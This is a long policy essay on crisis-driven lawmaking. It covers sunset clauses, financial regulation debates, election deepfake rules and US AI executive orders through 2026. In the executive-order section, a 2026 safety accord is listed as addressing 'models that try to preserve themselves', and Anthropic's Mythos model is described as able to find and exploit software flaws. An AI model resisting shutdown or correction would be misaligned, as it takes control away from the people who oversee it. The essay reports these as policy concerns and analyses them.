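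The PATRIOT Act did include a safeguard, a sunset clause under which sixteen of its surveillance provisions would expire at the end of 2005 unless Congress renewed them. *Regulating After Crises* (Blackman, 2011) quotes the law professors Larry Ribstein and Henry Butler, who recommended sunset clauses for rushed financial laws as well, citing how the PATRIOT Act's had made Congress reconsider contested powers.

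Those expiry clauses have a mixed record. In 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent. It gave the other two, including the one on business records, new expiry dates, then extended them several times with little change. By the 2015 review, the public knew about the bulk collection of telephone records, and Congress ended it before renewing the power. In 2020 the two chambers failed to agree, and the power lapsed. The expiry date mattered most when new information had come out, and that information came from a leak rather than the review process.

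### Whether crisis laws should expire

Scholars of financial regulation disagree about whether to welcome laws written after a crash. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale and the leading sceptic, argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that crises lead to bad laws in a predictable way. Legislators who want to be re-elected can't be seen to do nothing. Nobody yet understands what caused the crisis, so Congress adopts proposals that advocates had already prepared, often for a different problem. The American system then makes the mistakes very hard to correct.

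Romano's main examples are the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at several large companies, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the global financial crisis. Sarbanes-Oxley required auditors to vouch for a company's internal financial controls. Congress took the idea from a 1991 banking law, and nobody analysed what it would cost companies of other sizes and types. It took eight years to exempt the smallest firms. Dodd-Frank ran to 848 pages and called for 400 new rules and 87 studies, and by its first anniversary agencies had missed 104 deadlines. Romano suspects that such delegation suits legislators, who can take credit for acting and blame the agency for whatever goes wrong. The act did not address Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies, which she considers central to the crisis.

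This view of prepared proposals is more pessimistic than Kingdon's. A proposal drafted years earlier may be polished and still not address the problem that created the opportunity to pass it.

Romano proposes that crisis laws expire after five or six years unless Congress renews them. Each law would state the criteria for judging it, such as whether it had made banks safer and whether its benefits exceeded its cost. A panel of independent experts, with its own budget, would recommend renewal, revision or repeal, and the recommendation would go to a vote automatically if the committees did not act on it. She adds these requirements because legislators would otherwise treat the review as a formality once their constituents had moved on to other worries. In *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy*, Romano and Levin make a similar case on the grounds that financial markets keep changing after a law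 has passed, which could also be said of AI.

One of Romano's own examples, the Basel accords, suggests that haste is only part of the trouble. The accords are international standards for how much capital banks must hold. Expert central bankers and regulators began negotiating the second accord in 1998 and approved it in 2004, with no crisis of their own to respond to and little press attention. Romano judges the accords a failure that helped to cause the 2008 crisis, because they encouraged banks everywhere to hold the same kinds of mortgage assets. If experts with six years can go so badly wrong, giving legislators more time may improve their laws less than one would hope.

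John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, draws the opposite lesson from much the same history. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) starts from the economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective action. Small groups with a lot at stake, such as banks, organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake, such as investors, so the small groups win in ordinary times. A crisis makes it worthwhile for a politician to organise the large group, and a reform passes. Then the public loses interest, and the industry gets the reform relaxed, one provision at a time. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". If he is right, legislators who wait until things are calmer will not pass reforms.

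Romano and Coffee disagree most sharply about what happens after a crisis law passes. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated commercial banking from investment banking, and Congress took decades to repeal it. Romano takes that delay as proof that crisis laws are too hard to get rid of. Coffee considers the Act's long survival a success that later reforms failed to match. Evidence on how long laws last cannot settle this disagreement, because it depends on whether the law was any good.

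Coffee objects to sunset clauses because the industry would capture the review and because, he says, no empirical evidence supports such clauses. Romano replies that 35 states passed laws in the late 1970s requiring periodic reviews of their agencies, and that the limited, mostly qualitative research on these laws is favourable. She also denies that the public is helpless outside a crisis, because unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers lobby all year round and businesses often disagree with one another. She adds that Coffee cannot claim both that industry dominates the agencies and that agencies can be trusted to repair flawed laws. This last point is strong, but it does not answer his basic worry that a law with diffuse benefits is in danger whenever its renewal depends on public attention.

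### Vivid villains and lasting laws

Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, asks why Congress and regulators began to undo Dodd-Frank within a few years, while the laws that followed the crash of 1929 stood for about half a century. Part of his answer is that the public had only a vague idea of who the villain was in 2008, and that systemic risk, the danger that one large bank's failure will bring down others, is an abstraction. After a scandal as vivid as Bernie Madoff's fraud, he writes, no one could seriously propose repealing the regulation of mutual funds. But the financial industry did lobby to change the asset threshold at which a bank comes under special supervision, and Congress raised it from $50 billion to $250 billion. The rules on bankers' bonuses that Dodd-Frank had ordered never appeared.

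If Coffee is right, structural rules face a second disadvantage after they pass. He concedes that some of the retreat was sensible, since the $50 billion threshold was probably too low, and he offers the contrast with 1929 only as a possibility. The six laws fit his argument loosely. The drug amendments followed a vivid disaster and survived, but the privacy law also survived without one, partly because voters entrenched it. The ban on indecency addressed a vivid harm but was struck down as unconstitutional.

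His account implies a problem with sunset clauses. Suppose every hurried AI law expired after five years. A ban on nudification apps would easily pass again, since one recent case would be enough to justify it. Duties on hiring software would come up for renewal when few people were thinking about them apart from the companies that had to comply. A neutral expiry rule could therefore leave the law favouring vivid harms more than it did when first passed. Romano's expert panel is meant to prevent this, but politicians would still have the final vote.

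In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to postpone its main structural duties before most companies had to meet them. This counts against Coffee's view that Europe was safer from such retreats because no single election or party can take over the EU's institutions and lobbyists have no one leader to win over.

### Counting crisis laws

Romano (2024) later tested part of her theory in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*. She counted ten of 25 important American banking laws from 1927 to 2010 as crisis-driven, meaning that Congress passed them during one of three banking crises or within two years of its end. She estimated that the odds of Congress passing an important banking law in a given year were about four times higher in these periods, though the true figure could be anything from 1.3 to 11 times. The crisis laws also contained significantly more regulation,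 judging by the constraints in their text and by their complexity, although the effect was much weaker for one of the three crises.

This is the best quantitative evidence that laws passed under pressure can be broad. But the definition of a crisis law is loose. The savings and loan crisis lasted from 1984 to 1991, so any important banking law in a ten-year stretch qualifies. A financial crash is also unusual because it is a structural failure that becomes visible all at once, whereas a deepfake scandal does not point to a comparable system.

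Other researchers doubt that crises matter so much. In *Financial Crises and Legislation* (2022), Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge ranked laws by how often later sources cite them, much as a search engine ranks pages. The claim that Congress passes major financial laws only in crises fitted securities laws well but banking laws far less. Romano considers their list unsuitable for testing her theory. In *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), Conti-Brown and Feinstein examined seven major financial laws from 1913 to 2020 and found no regular pattern in what prompted them, with triggers including close elections, a giant bank merger and a pandemic. They also found that advocates rarely got their prepared proposals through without substantial changes, which contradicts Romano's view that Congress adopts ready-made proposals. A weakness of the study is that, like any small set of famous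 laws, its seven cases leave out the occasions when nothing passed.

### When a crisis changes little

The historian Edward Balleisen and his colleagues acknowledge this problem in *Policy Shock*, a book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain that they studied cases in which some change had usually followed, because they wanted to know how regulation changes after a crisis, not whether it does. They note that some crises produce little new regulation, perhaps including Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy. They also note that Congress created the American acid rain programme in 1990 without a preceding crisis, even though acid rain is a structural harm, with millions of sources and no single date.

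The project behind *Policy Shock* was designed to compare countries as well as events. Slides published by the risk-governance organisation IRGC (2014) list separate studies of how American, German, French and Japanese regulators responded to nuclear accidents. According to the publisher, the responses in the book range from changes that merely disguise inaction to new incentives, transparency rules and reorganised institutions. The type of event evidently does not determine the type of law that follows, which matches the finding that mass shootings led some American states to loosen their gun laws.

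Martin Lodge and Christopher Hood came to a similar conclusion from much smaller events. In *Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies* (2002), they compared how Western European countries regulated dangerous dogs. In the right political conditions, a single dog bite could leave ministers with a "forced choice", in which they had to act. But when Lodge and Hood compared Germany and the United Kingdom more closely, they found that institutions still shaped the response, even when the crisis had temporarily removed the usual obstacles.

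British ministers wrote the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 after a series of attacks that spring, and it took effect in August. Its best-known provision bans particular types of dog, such as the pit bull terrier. A type of dog is easier to picture and to name in a statute than the ways in which thousands of owners breed, train and neglect their animals. Parliament had to amend the Act in 1997 and 2014. *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2025) recounts that the High Court called it "a notoriously ill-conceived statute" in 2008.

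Enforcement of the act declined sooner than confidence in its drafting. Harding (2022), in *Responses to the issue of status dogs*, reports Lodge and Hood's finding that the police enforced it vigorously for a short period and patchily after that. A ban on a vivid harm can therefore lose its force without being repealed. Lawson (2019), in *Dogs and the Criminology of Control*, studies three decades of later attempts at dog control in England and Wales.

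## Rules on AI fakes adopted before elections

Nobody can postpone an election to give rule-makers more time, so if any deadline steers them towards vivid harms, an election should. Between December 2023 and September 2024, South Korea's parliament, the American telephone regulator, Brazil's electoral court and California's legislature all adopted rules on AI fakes, each with a vote less than eight months away.

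| Rule | Adopted, and the vote ahead | Conduct banned | Penalty | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, election law | 20 December 2023; 10 April 2024 | Realistic AI fakes in campaigning, labelled or not, in the last 90 days | Up to 7 years in prison, or a fine of 10 to 50 million won | 129 fakes found in the first three weeks |
| US, ruling on AI voices | 2 February 2024, announced 8 February; primaries under way | Calls with an AI voice that the recipient has not agreed to | $500 to $1,500 a call in private lawsuits, plus official fines | Main offender fined under an older law; he refuses to pay |
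| Brazil, electoral court resolution | 27 February 2024; 6 October 2024 | Deepfakes for or against a candidate; other AI content without a label | Loss of candidacy or office; liability for platforms | Removal orders from local electoral judges |
| California, AB 2839 | 17 September 2024; 5 November 2024 | Deceptive fakes of candidates, election officials or voting equipment, from 120 days before a vote | Damages and legal costs | Suspended after 15 days, struck down in August 2025 |
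| California, AB 2655 | Same day, in force from January 2025 | Large platforms leaving up reported fakes of candidates near a vote | Court orders | Struck down in August 2025; state appealed |

### The New Hampshire robocall

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, 9,581 calls went out to voters in a voice that sounded like President Biden's, telling them to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which fined the organiser, political consultant Steve Kramer, shows how little work this took. Kramer emailed his script to an acquaintance at 8:57 on the Saturday morning and had two finished recordings by 10:13. They cost $150. He made the calls appear to come from the phone of a former chair of the state party, who was leading a write-in campaign for Biden.

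This harm is about as vivid as possible by the four checks, and Kramer says he meant it to be. He testified that he had wanted to send a wake-up call about AI, and that the call would be his "one good deed this year" (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). He also told investigators that he chose that phone number partly because its owner had contacts in the media. If he is telling the truth, he created a focusing event on purpose, which is more than Kuran and Sunstein's availability entrepreneurs usually do. But he was facing decades in prison when he gave this explanation in court.

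Eighteen days after the calls, the FCC announced that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers need the recipient's prior consent. Most of the work on this decision came before the calls. According to the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the agency had opened an inquiry in November 2023 and had already suggested that the old law covered cloned voices. On 16 January, five days before the robocall, 26 state attorneys general asked it to adopt that reading. Nobody who commented opposed it. The scandal therefore probably brought forward a decision that was nearly ready, as Kingdon's theory would predict. The decision also covers scams in which a cloned voice begs a grandparent for money.

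According to *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a law firm's note, AI robocalls are legal under the same restrictions as other recorded calls, although headlines about the ruling described them as newly illegal. Kramer's $6 million fine, about $626 a call, did not depend on the ruling. It rests on a 2009 law against falsifying caller ID, which he would also have broken if he had used a human impersonator.

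In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 charges of impersonating a candidate. His lawyers had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it. Kramer has refused to pay the fine. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he also refuses to pay $22,500 that a federal court awarded to three voters after he failed to appear. Lingo Telecom, the company that transmitted the calls, had a business to protect and settled for $1 million. Such rules may therefore be easier to enforce against companies with a business to protect.

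### California's laws in court

California's legislature cited the Biden robocall as a reason for AB 2839. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a conservative commentator, posted a video in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom mentioned the video when he signed the bill, but legislators had introduced the bill in February, months before the video appeared, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

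Both laws came late for the November election. AB 2839 applies from 120 days before an election, and in some cases for 60 days after one, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. When Newsom signed it, 71 of the 120 days before the vote had passed. Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, and Judge John Mendez suspended the law on 2 October, so it was in force for 15 days of the campaign. AB 2655, the duty on platforms, did not take effect until January.

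Mendez's final decision, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), is the most careful examination so far of what the American constitution allows a rule against election fakes to do. He accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that the state has a compelling interest in dealing with them, but the law failed because of its methods. It punished fakes that hurt a candidate's prospects but not flattering ones, covered content that was only "reasonably likely" to do harm, and let anyone who had received a fake seek damages, even from people who had merely reposted it. Satirists had to attach a disclaimer, which would have been too large to fit on Kohls's videos, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the case page of the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him.

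Mendez also described narrower laws that might survive. California could ban only lies about the time, place or manner of voting, or allow lawsuits only by candidates who had suffered actual harm. Kramer's robocall would come close to breaking the first law, since prosecutors said it implied that voting in January would prevent people from voting in November.

He had struck down AB 2655 a few weeks earlier, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported. Kohls's lawyers say he based the ruling on Section 230, the legal shield for websites that Congress passed in 1996 along with its ban on online indecency. On their account, a provision passed with one rule against a vivid harm was later used to strike down another. The state appealed, and by March 2026 both sides had filed briefs.

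The legislature had about seven months to consider AB 2839, so haste is a weak explanation for the flaws Mendez found, which were choices about who could sue and what counted as harm. A third law signed the same day only requires political committees to disclose AI in their own advertisements, and Kohls's suit did not challenge it.

In the same legislative session, the deepfake bills passed, while AB 2930, a bill on discrimination by automated decision systems, died on the last day, 31 August. Nothing suggests that the deepfake bills displaced it, although the outcome resembles the pattern critics describe. Legislators had already narrowed AB 2930 to employment under pressure from business groups, and its author then chose not to proceed. Lack of time does not seem to have been the main problem.

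### Two stricter regimes

South Korea bans campaigning with realistic AI-generated images, video or sound in the last 90 days before an election, even if the material is labelled or candidates make it of themselves. Before that period, such material is allowed if it is labelled. In the 2022 presidential campaign, Yoon Suk Yeol's team had openly used an AI avatar of him with his approval. The new ban would have prohibited that avatar in the last 90 days, along with any malicious fake.

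South Korea's election commission has mostly dealt with violations by having posts removed, which is quicker than prosecution. It found 129 violations in the first three weeks of the ban and thousands during the 2025 presidential campaign. The increase could mean that the ban does not deter people, that the tools have become easier to use or that the commission searches harder, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which. Parliament remained interested in AI after the ban and passed a general law on it a year later.

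Brazil fits least well with the claim that hurried rules are narrow. Its Superior Electoral Court writes detailed campaign rules for each election and by law must finish them by 5 March of the election year. It approved the AI rules on 27 February 2024. They ban deepfakes and chatbots that pose as a candidate, but they also impose structural duties on platforms, which must assess how their services affect the integrity of the election and improve their recommendation systems where these cause problems. The court was amending a 2019 resolution, though, so most of the text already existed.

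Google stopped accepting political advertisements in Brazil in May 2024 because of the record-keeping that the broader duties required. A candidate who uses a deepfake can lose office, but enforcement fell to local judges handling thousands of municipal contests, who mainly ordered content removed. That makes it hard to judge whether the severe penalty deterred anyone.

### Whether the harm arrived

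In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation as the most severe short-term global risk. At the end of that year the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examined every case that *WIRED* had collected from elections worldwide. In 39 of the 78, nobody had intended to deceive. For example, a candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid reprisals. The researchers estimated that fakes similar to the other 39 would each have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. They pointed out that a decent impressionist could have made the Biden robocall.

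Britain's Alan Turing Institute reached similar conclusions in 2024. By May it had found signs of AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since the start of 2023, but no clear change in any result from what the polls had predicted. That November it found no evidence that AI fakes had altered the American presidential result, but cautioned that researchers had too little data on what voters saw and believed to rule out an effect.

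The totals depend heavily on who is counting. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites an international scientific panel that found 215 cases in 50 countries with competitive national elections in 2024. But Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, collected 231 around the American election alone, between May and December. *WIRED*'s 78 were evidently a sample of the cases that journalists noticed. The higher counts weaken any claim that fakes were rare, but they do less to weaken the finding about cost.

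One explanation for the quiet year is that deception was risky for the people who might have tried it. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants tended to make their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, to limit legal and reputational risks. If so, the rules may have prevented some harm, although in most places they were too new or too weakly enforced to be the full explanation.

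The American midterm elections of November 2026 looked different. By mid-October the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks campaign advertising, had found more than 220 advertisements with AI-generated material, most of which did not disclose it, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Raw Story is a partisan outlet, but the count is Wesleyan's. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* finding that Republican campaigns and their allies produced more than 80% of such advertisements. If the $137 million and the 220 advertisements refer to roughly the same set, each advertisement cost about $600,000, presumably nearly all of it for airtime. This fits the Knight researchers' argument that distributing falsehoods is the expensive part, and it means that AI fakes now have substantial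 funding.

*The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes advertisements featuring defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card. These fakes come from campaigns and political committees, whereas Kramer concealed his identity with someone else's phone number. A disclosure rule is much easier to enforce against a registered committee than against an anonymous caller. Yet *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) noted in late October that no federal law regulates AI in political advertising. The Federal Election Commission considered writing a rule but decided against it in September 2024. The party that controls Congress makes most of the advertisements, so it has little reason to change this, much as the party in power determined how mass shootings affected state gun laws.

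These counts date from before the vote on 3 November and measure how much AI content campaigns made, not whether it changed anyone's mind. The 2024 findings can't settle that for 2026 either, because the tools were weaker then and had fewer official users. The people who wrote rules in 2024 may have been early rather than mistaken.

### The slower risks

The bans in the table do little about two other ways AI could affect an election. The first is targeted persuasion, in which a campaign uses personal data to send each voter the message most likely to persuade them. Targeting fails all four checks because every message may be true, nobody is impersonated, no two voters need see the same message, and a harmful effect would show up only in a comparison of large groups.

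The second is falling trust in true information. Once people know that anyone can fake a recording, a politician caught on tape can say the tape is fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. After a deepfake in the Texas contest between Ken Paxton and James Talarico, Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported experts' fear that voters would begin to doubt real material as well as fall for fakes. Texas has banned deceptive deepfake videos since 2019, but only in the last 30 days before a vote, so the ban is poorly suited to doubt that builds up all year.

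*Don't Panic Yet*, a longer report from the Knight Institute, lists lower trust in democracy among the possible results of alarmist talk about AI and elections. It also argues that focusing on election misuse can divert people from other harms. The 78-case review suggests that the vivid harm appeals because people find it oddly comforting to blame AI, which makes a problem of political polarisation and failing newspapers look like one with a discrete solution. These are arguments about how the debate works, and neither paper measures whether attention to fakes displaces attention to other harms.

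The European Union's regulation on political advertising restricts targeting but does not ban deepfakes. Each paid political message must carry a label naming its sponsor and the election it concerns, with information on its cost and whether the sponsor targeted it. Online advertisers may use personal data to target people only if those people have given the data themselves and agreed to that specific use. They may not build profiles from sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. Foreign sponsors may not advertise in the three months before a vote, and fines can reach 6% of annual turnover.

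The Commission proposed the EU's regulation on political advertising in November 2021, more than three years after the Cambridge Analytica scandal drew attention to political targeting. It wanted the rules to apply well before the European Parliament election of June 2024, but the EU adopted them only in March 2024, and most of the duties began in October 2025. So this structural rule missed the election it was meant for, despite being proposed two and a half years earlier. It was late because the negotiators had more to agree on, not because a rule on deepfakes displaced it. They had to decide what counts as political advertising, for example, and that definition alone could affect every charity that campaigns on a public issue.

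The EU's rules on political advertising also had an unwanted effect. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU before the duties began, complaining that the rules were unworkable. This ends paid political targeting on their services, but it also deprives small parties of a cheap way to reach voters, and campaigns can still post whatever they like for free.

### Whether a narrow rule was the best available

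Lawmakers had good reasons to regulate deepfakes first. An official can often establish within a day that a recording is fake or that a message gives the wrong voting date. No official could show during a campaign that targeting had swayed voters unfairly, and the winner would be in office by the time researchers established this. A ban that applies only briefly also restricts less speech than a permanent one. If a regulator has eleven weeks, as South Korea's parliament had between voting for its ban and the last month before the general election, a removal order may be the only tool that works.

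However, American officials already had laws that covered the worst case. The FCC used statutes from 1991 and 2009 against the robocall, and Mendez listed defamation, privacy and copyright law among the remedies for people whose likeness is faked. Where old laws already apply, a new ban may add little except the appearance of action. But the New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer under such an old law, so there are gaps. A short statute against lies about voting procedure would close the gap in his case if it covered unofficial primaries.

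Deadlines did not always favour narrow rules. California's disclosure law and Brazil's platform duties met the same kind of deadline as the bans, and a requirement that campaigns publish whom they target might meet one too. Elections, unlike scandals, recur on a schedule, so a rule that misses one can be in place for the next. The EU's advertising rules came too late for 2024, but they will have been in force for more than three years when Europeans next elect their Parliament, in 2029.

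## Executive orders on AI signed under time pressure, 2023 to 2026

A US executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can impose duties on companies only where Congress has already given the president that power. The president can sign one on any day without a vote, and so doesn't run out of time to negotiate as a legislature does in the last week of a session. Structural rules should therefore be easier to include. Presidents still hurry, because they want something to show at a summit or before an election, or because an event has made waiting look careless.

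Joe Biden signed a long order on AI in October 2023. In 2026 Donald Trump signed two, and announced two sets of voluntary promises by technology companies: a pledge on electricity costs and an accord on safety.

| Measure | Date | Pressure to act | Harms it addresses | Who has to do something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order | 30 October 2023 | British AI summit two days later | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, bias, lost jobs, weak competition | Federal agencies and developers of the largest models |
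| Power pledge | 4 March 2026 | Worry about electricity bills | Cost of data centres to households | Nobody by law; seven companies made promises |
| Trump's cyber order | 2 June 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos model | Cyberattacks that use AI | Federal agencies |
| Renaming order | 29 September 2026 | Midterm elections five weeks later | None | Federal agencies |
| Safety accord | 29 September 2026 | The same elections | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, models that try to preserve themselves | Nobody by law; six companies made promises |

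### Jobs, competition and civil rights in Biden's order

Biden signed his order two days before Britain opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which was mainly about the dangers of the most capable models. Much of the 36-page order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is about slower harms, which an order shaped only by the summit's date might have said little about.

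| Subject | What the order told agencies to do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Use existing powers against collusion and concentrated control of key inputs | No date |
| Jobs | Report on AI's effects on the labour market and on help for displaced workers | 180 days |
| Working conditions | Publish best practices for employers on job losses, pay and monitoring | 180 days |
| Public benefits | Plan for fair use of automated systems, with appeals to a human | 180 days |
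| Housing | Issue guidance on tenant-screening software that may break the law | 180 days |
| Hiring | Publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination by hiring software | 365 days |
| Criminal justice | Report on AI in sentencing, bail and predictive policing | 365 days |
| Most capable models | Require developers to report their training plans, security and test results | 90 days |

By the four checks, every row except the last concerns a structural harm. The order is therefore a clear counterexample to the idea that hurried rule-makers leave such harms out, though a weaker one than the table suggests, because only the last row created a new duty for companies. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences) had to tell the government and share the results of safety tests, including tests of whether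 the model made it easier to develop biological weapons or find flaws in software. Biden could require this under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

The provisions in the other rows mostly led to reports and guidance. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies the order as applying mainly to the government. The competition section has the softest wording. It sets no deadline and only encourages the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an independent regulator, to consider using its powers. So Biden's order covered structural harms widely but reserved compulsion for the risk of catastrophe, which would be vivid in the case of a biological attack.

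It is hard to know how much the summit hurried the drafting, as opposed to the signing. Officials already had some of the material, since the civil rights part builds on the government's published Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and AI Risk Management Framework. The drafters also left much of the difficult work for later, with internal deadlines that run from 30 days, for a transport council to assess what guidance it needed, to 540 days, for four new research institutes. A president can sign an order like this in time for almost any summit, because the agencies have to work out the details. Romano made a similar complaint about the Dodd-Frank Act.

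Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it. The one-year deadlines had passed by then, but the deadline for the research institutes was still three months away. The duty on developers ended along with the tasks on jobs and bias, so the vivid part of the order lasted no longer than the structural parts. In June 2026 the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) credited him with eliminating his predecessor's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". The same fact sheet announced an order on government access to the most capable models, a subject one of those policies had also covered.

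### Mythos and the cancelled ceremony

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company declined to release it to the public. Anthropic let selected partners use it for defence through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 30 April the administration blocked an expansion of that programme, according to the law firm Jones Walker. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Mythos had found thousands of flaws by June.

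The administration then drafted an order, and Frazier and Rozenshtein describe what happened to it in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. It called the event off about three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already in the air. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had telephoned him that morning and reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that a voluntary review would become a licensing system and help China catch up. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had also spoken to Trump in the hours before, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One Axios source said Trump "just hates regulation".

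Twelve days later Trump signed a revised version without a ceremony. Senior aides had persuaded him that he could not put off a framework forever, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The main change cut the government's time to examine a model from 90 days to 30.

The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, mostly tells the government to defend itself. Within 30 days, officials had to set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding and repairing software flaws. Within 60 days, they had to design a secret test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for developers to submit models for review. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. It also tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to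 break into computers, under existing laws. It does not mention bias, jobs or competition, nor does it mention biological weapons, which Biden's reporting duty had covered.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives a model to "other trusted partners", which may be long before the public gets it. Several news reports instead described the period as a review before public release. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), a note for the law firm's clients, points out this difference and adds that the order defines neither "trusted partners" nor the models it covers.

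The shorter review may also have been more practical. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who observed that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every developer took part, officials would be reviewing about six models at any time with a 90-day review and about two with a 30-day one. Two would be much easier for the government's small testing centre to manage.

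### Whether a capability can act like a disaster

AFP's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) reports that concern about the AI model Mythos triggered the order. If so, concern about a model prompted the kind of action that normally follows a disaster, although no hacker had used the model to rob a bank or shut down a hospital.

Mythos meets part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. The announcement was sudden, such announcements are rare, and it pointed to worse harm to come. But the harm would not fall on one place or group, because the same software runs nearly everywhere. People also did not all learn about the danger at once, because Anthropic knew first and chose the date and wording of the public announcement.

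That control over the news made the event easier to dispute than a flood. In October 2025 Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fearmongering about safety as a strategy of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules that would burden its rivals. Someone who believes this will see an alarming announcement from Anthropic as more evidence of the strategy. A disaster with victims would have been harder to dismiss over the telephone on the morning of a signing.

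In other ways Mythos had much the same effect as a disaster. The order covers the one kind of danger the model had demonstrated. The announcement also changed who dealt with the issue. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that the Treasury got its unusual role in cybersecurity because its secretary, Scott Bessent, had become prominent in AI policy after Mythos. Baumgartner and Jones describe similar shifts when an issue leaves the specialists who used to handle it. As with Love Canal, part of the solution already existed. The Commerce Department had signed agreements with leading developers to test their models before release, and the order mainly added coordination.

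No election, summit or expiring law set a date for signing in June, so the order is a fairly clean case of an event without a deadline. It was still narrow. The delay in May gave officials twelve more days, which they used to weaken the text rather than broaden it. This is some evidence that the event matters more than the deadline, but one order from one president cannot be strong evidence.

The order may also add to a structural harm. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who think the risk is worth taking, note that officials who help choose the trusted partners can favour some over others, using a secret test that outsiders cannot check. According to an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, the partners may have privileged access indefinitely. If developers take part, the scheme could give the government lasting control over who gets the best models, which is much like what went wrong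 with the PATRIOT Act.

In May, before Trump signed, Frazier and Rozenshtein had feared a different outcome. They argued that without a settled procedure, the government would respond to the first serious AI cyberattack with whatever the White House could put together under pressure, and would probably go too far. The blocked expansion of Project Glasswing partly supports this, because it showed that the administration was already willing to intervene case by case without a published rule.

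### A new name and a promise

On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections, Trump signed an order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the federal government. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that agencies must use the new term in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The order gives the new term the same meaning as the old one has in US law, so it imposes no new duties on companies or products. It also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress, which would have to pass a law to change the statute.

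The order came together quickly. Trump proposed the name in a speech at the United Nations about a week earlier, then asked his followers on social media to choose between two versions. More than 50,000 people voted, and 65% preferred "super intelligence" to "superior intelligence".

The accord signed on the same day is more substantial, but it binds nobody by law. Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, the chip maker. According to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), it asks each company for four layers of control:

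- internal checks on what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use
- a team inside the company that makes sure these checks work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

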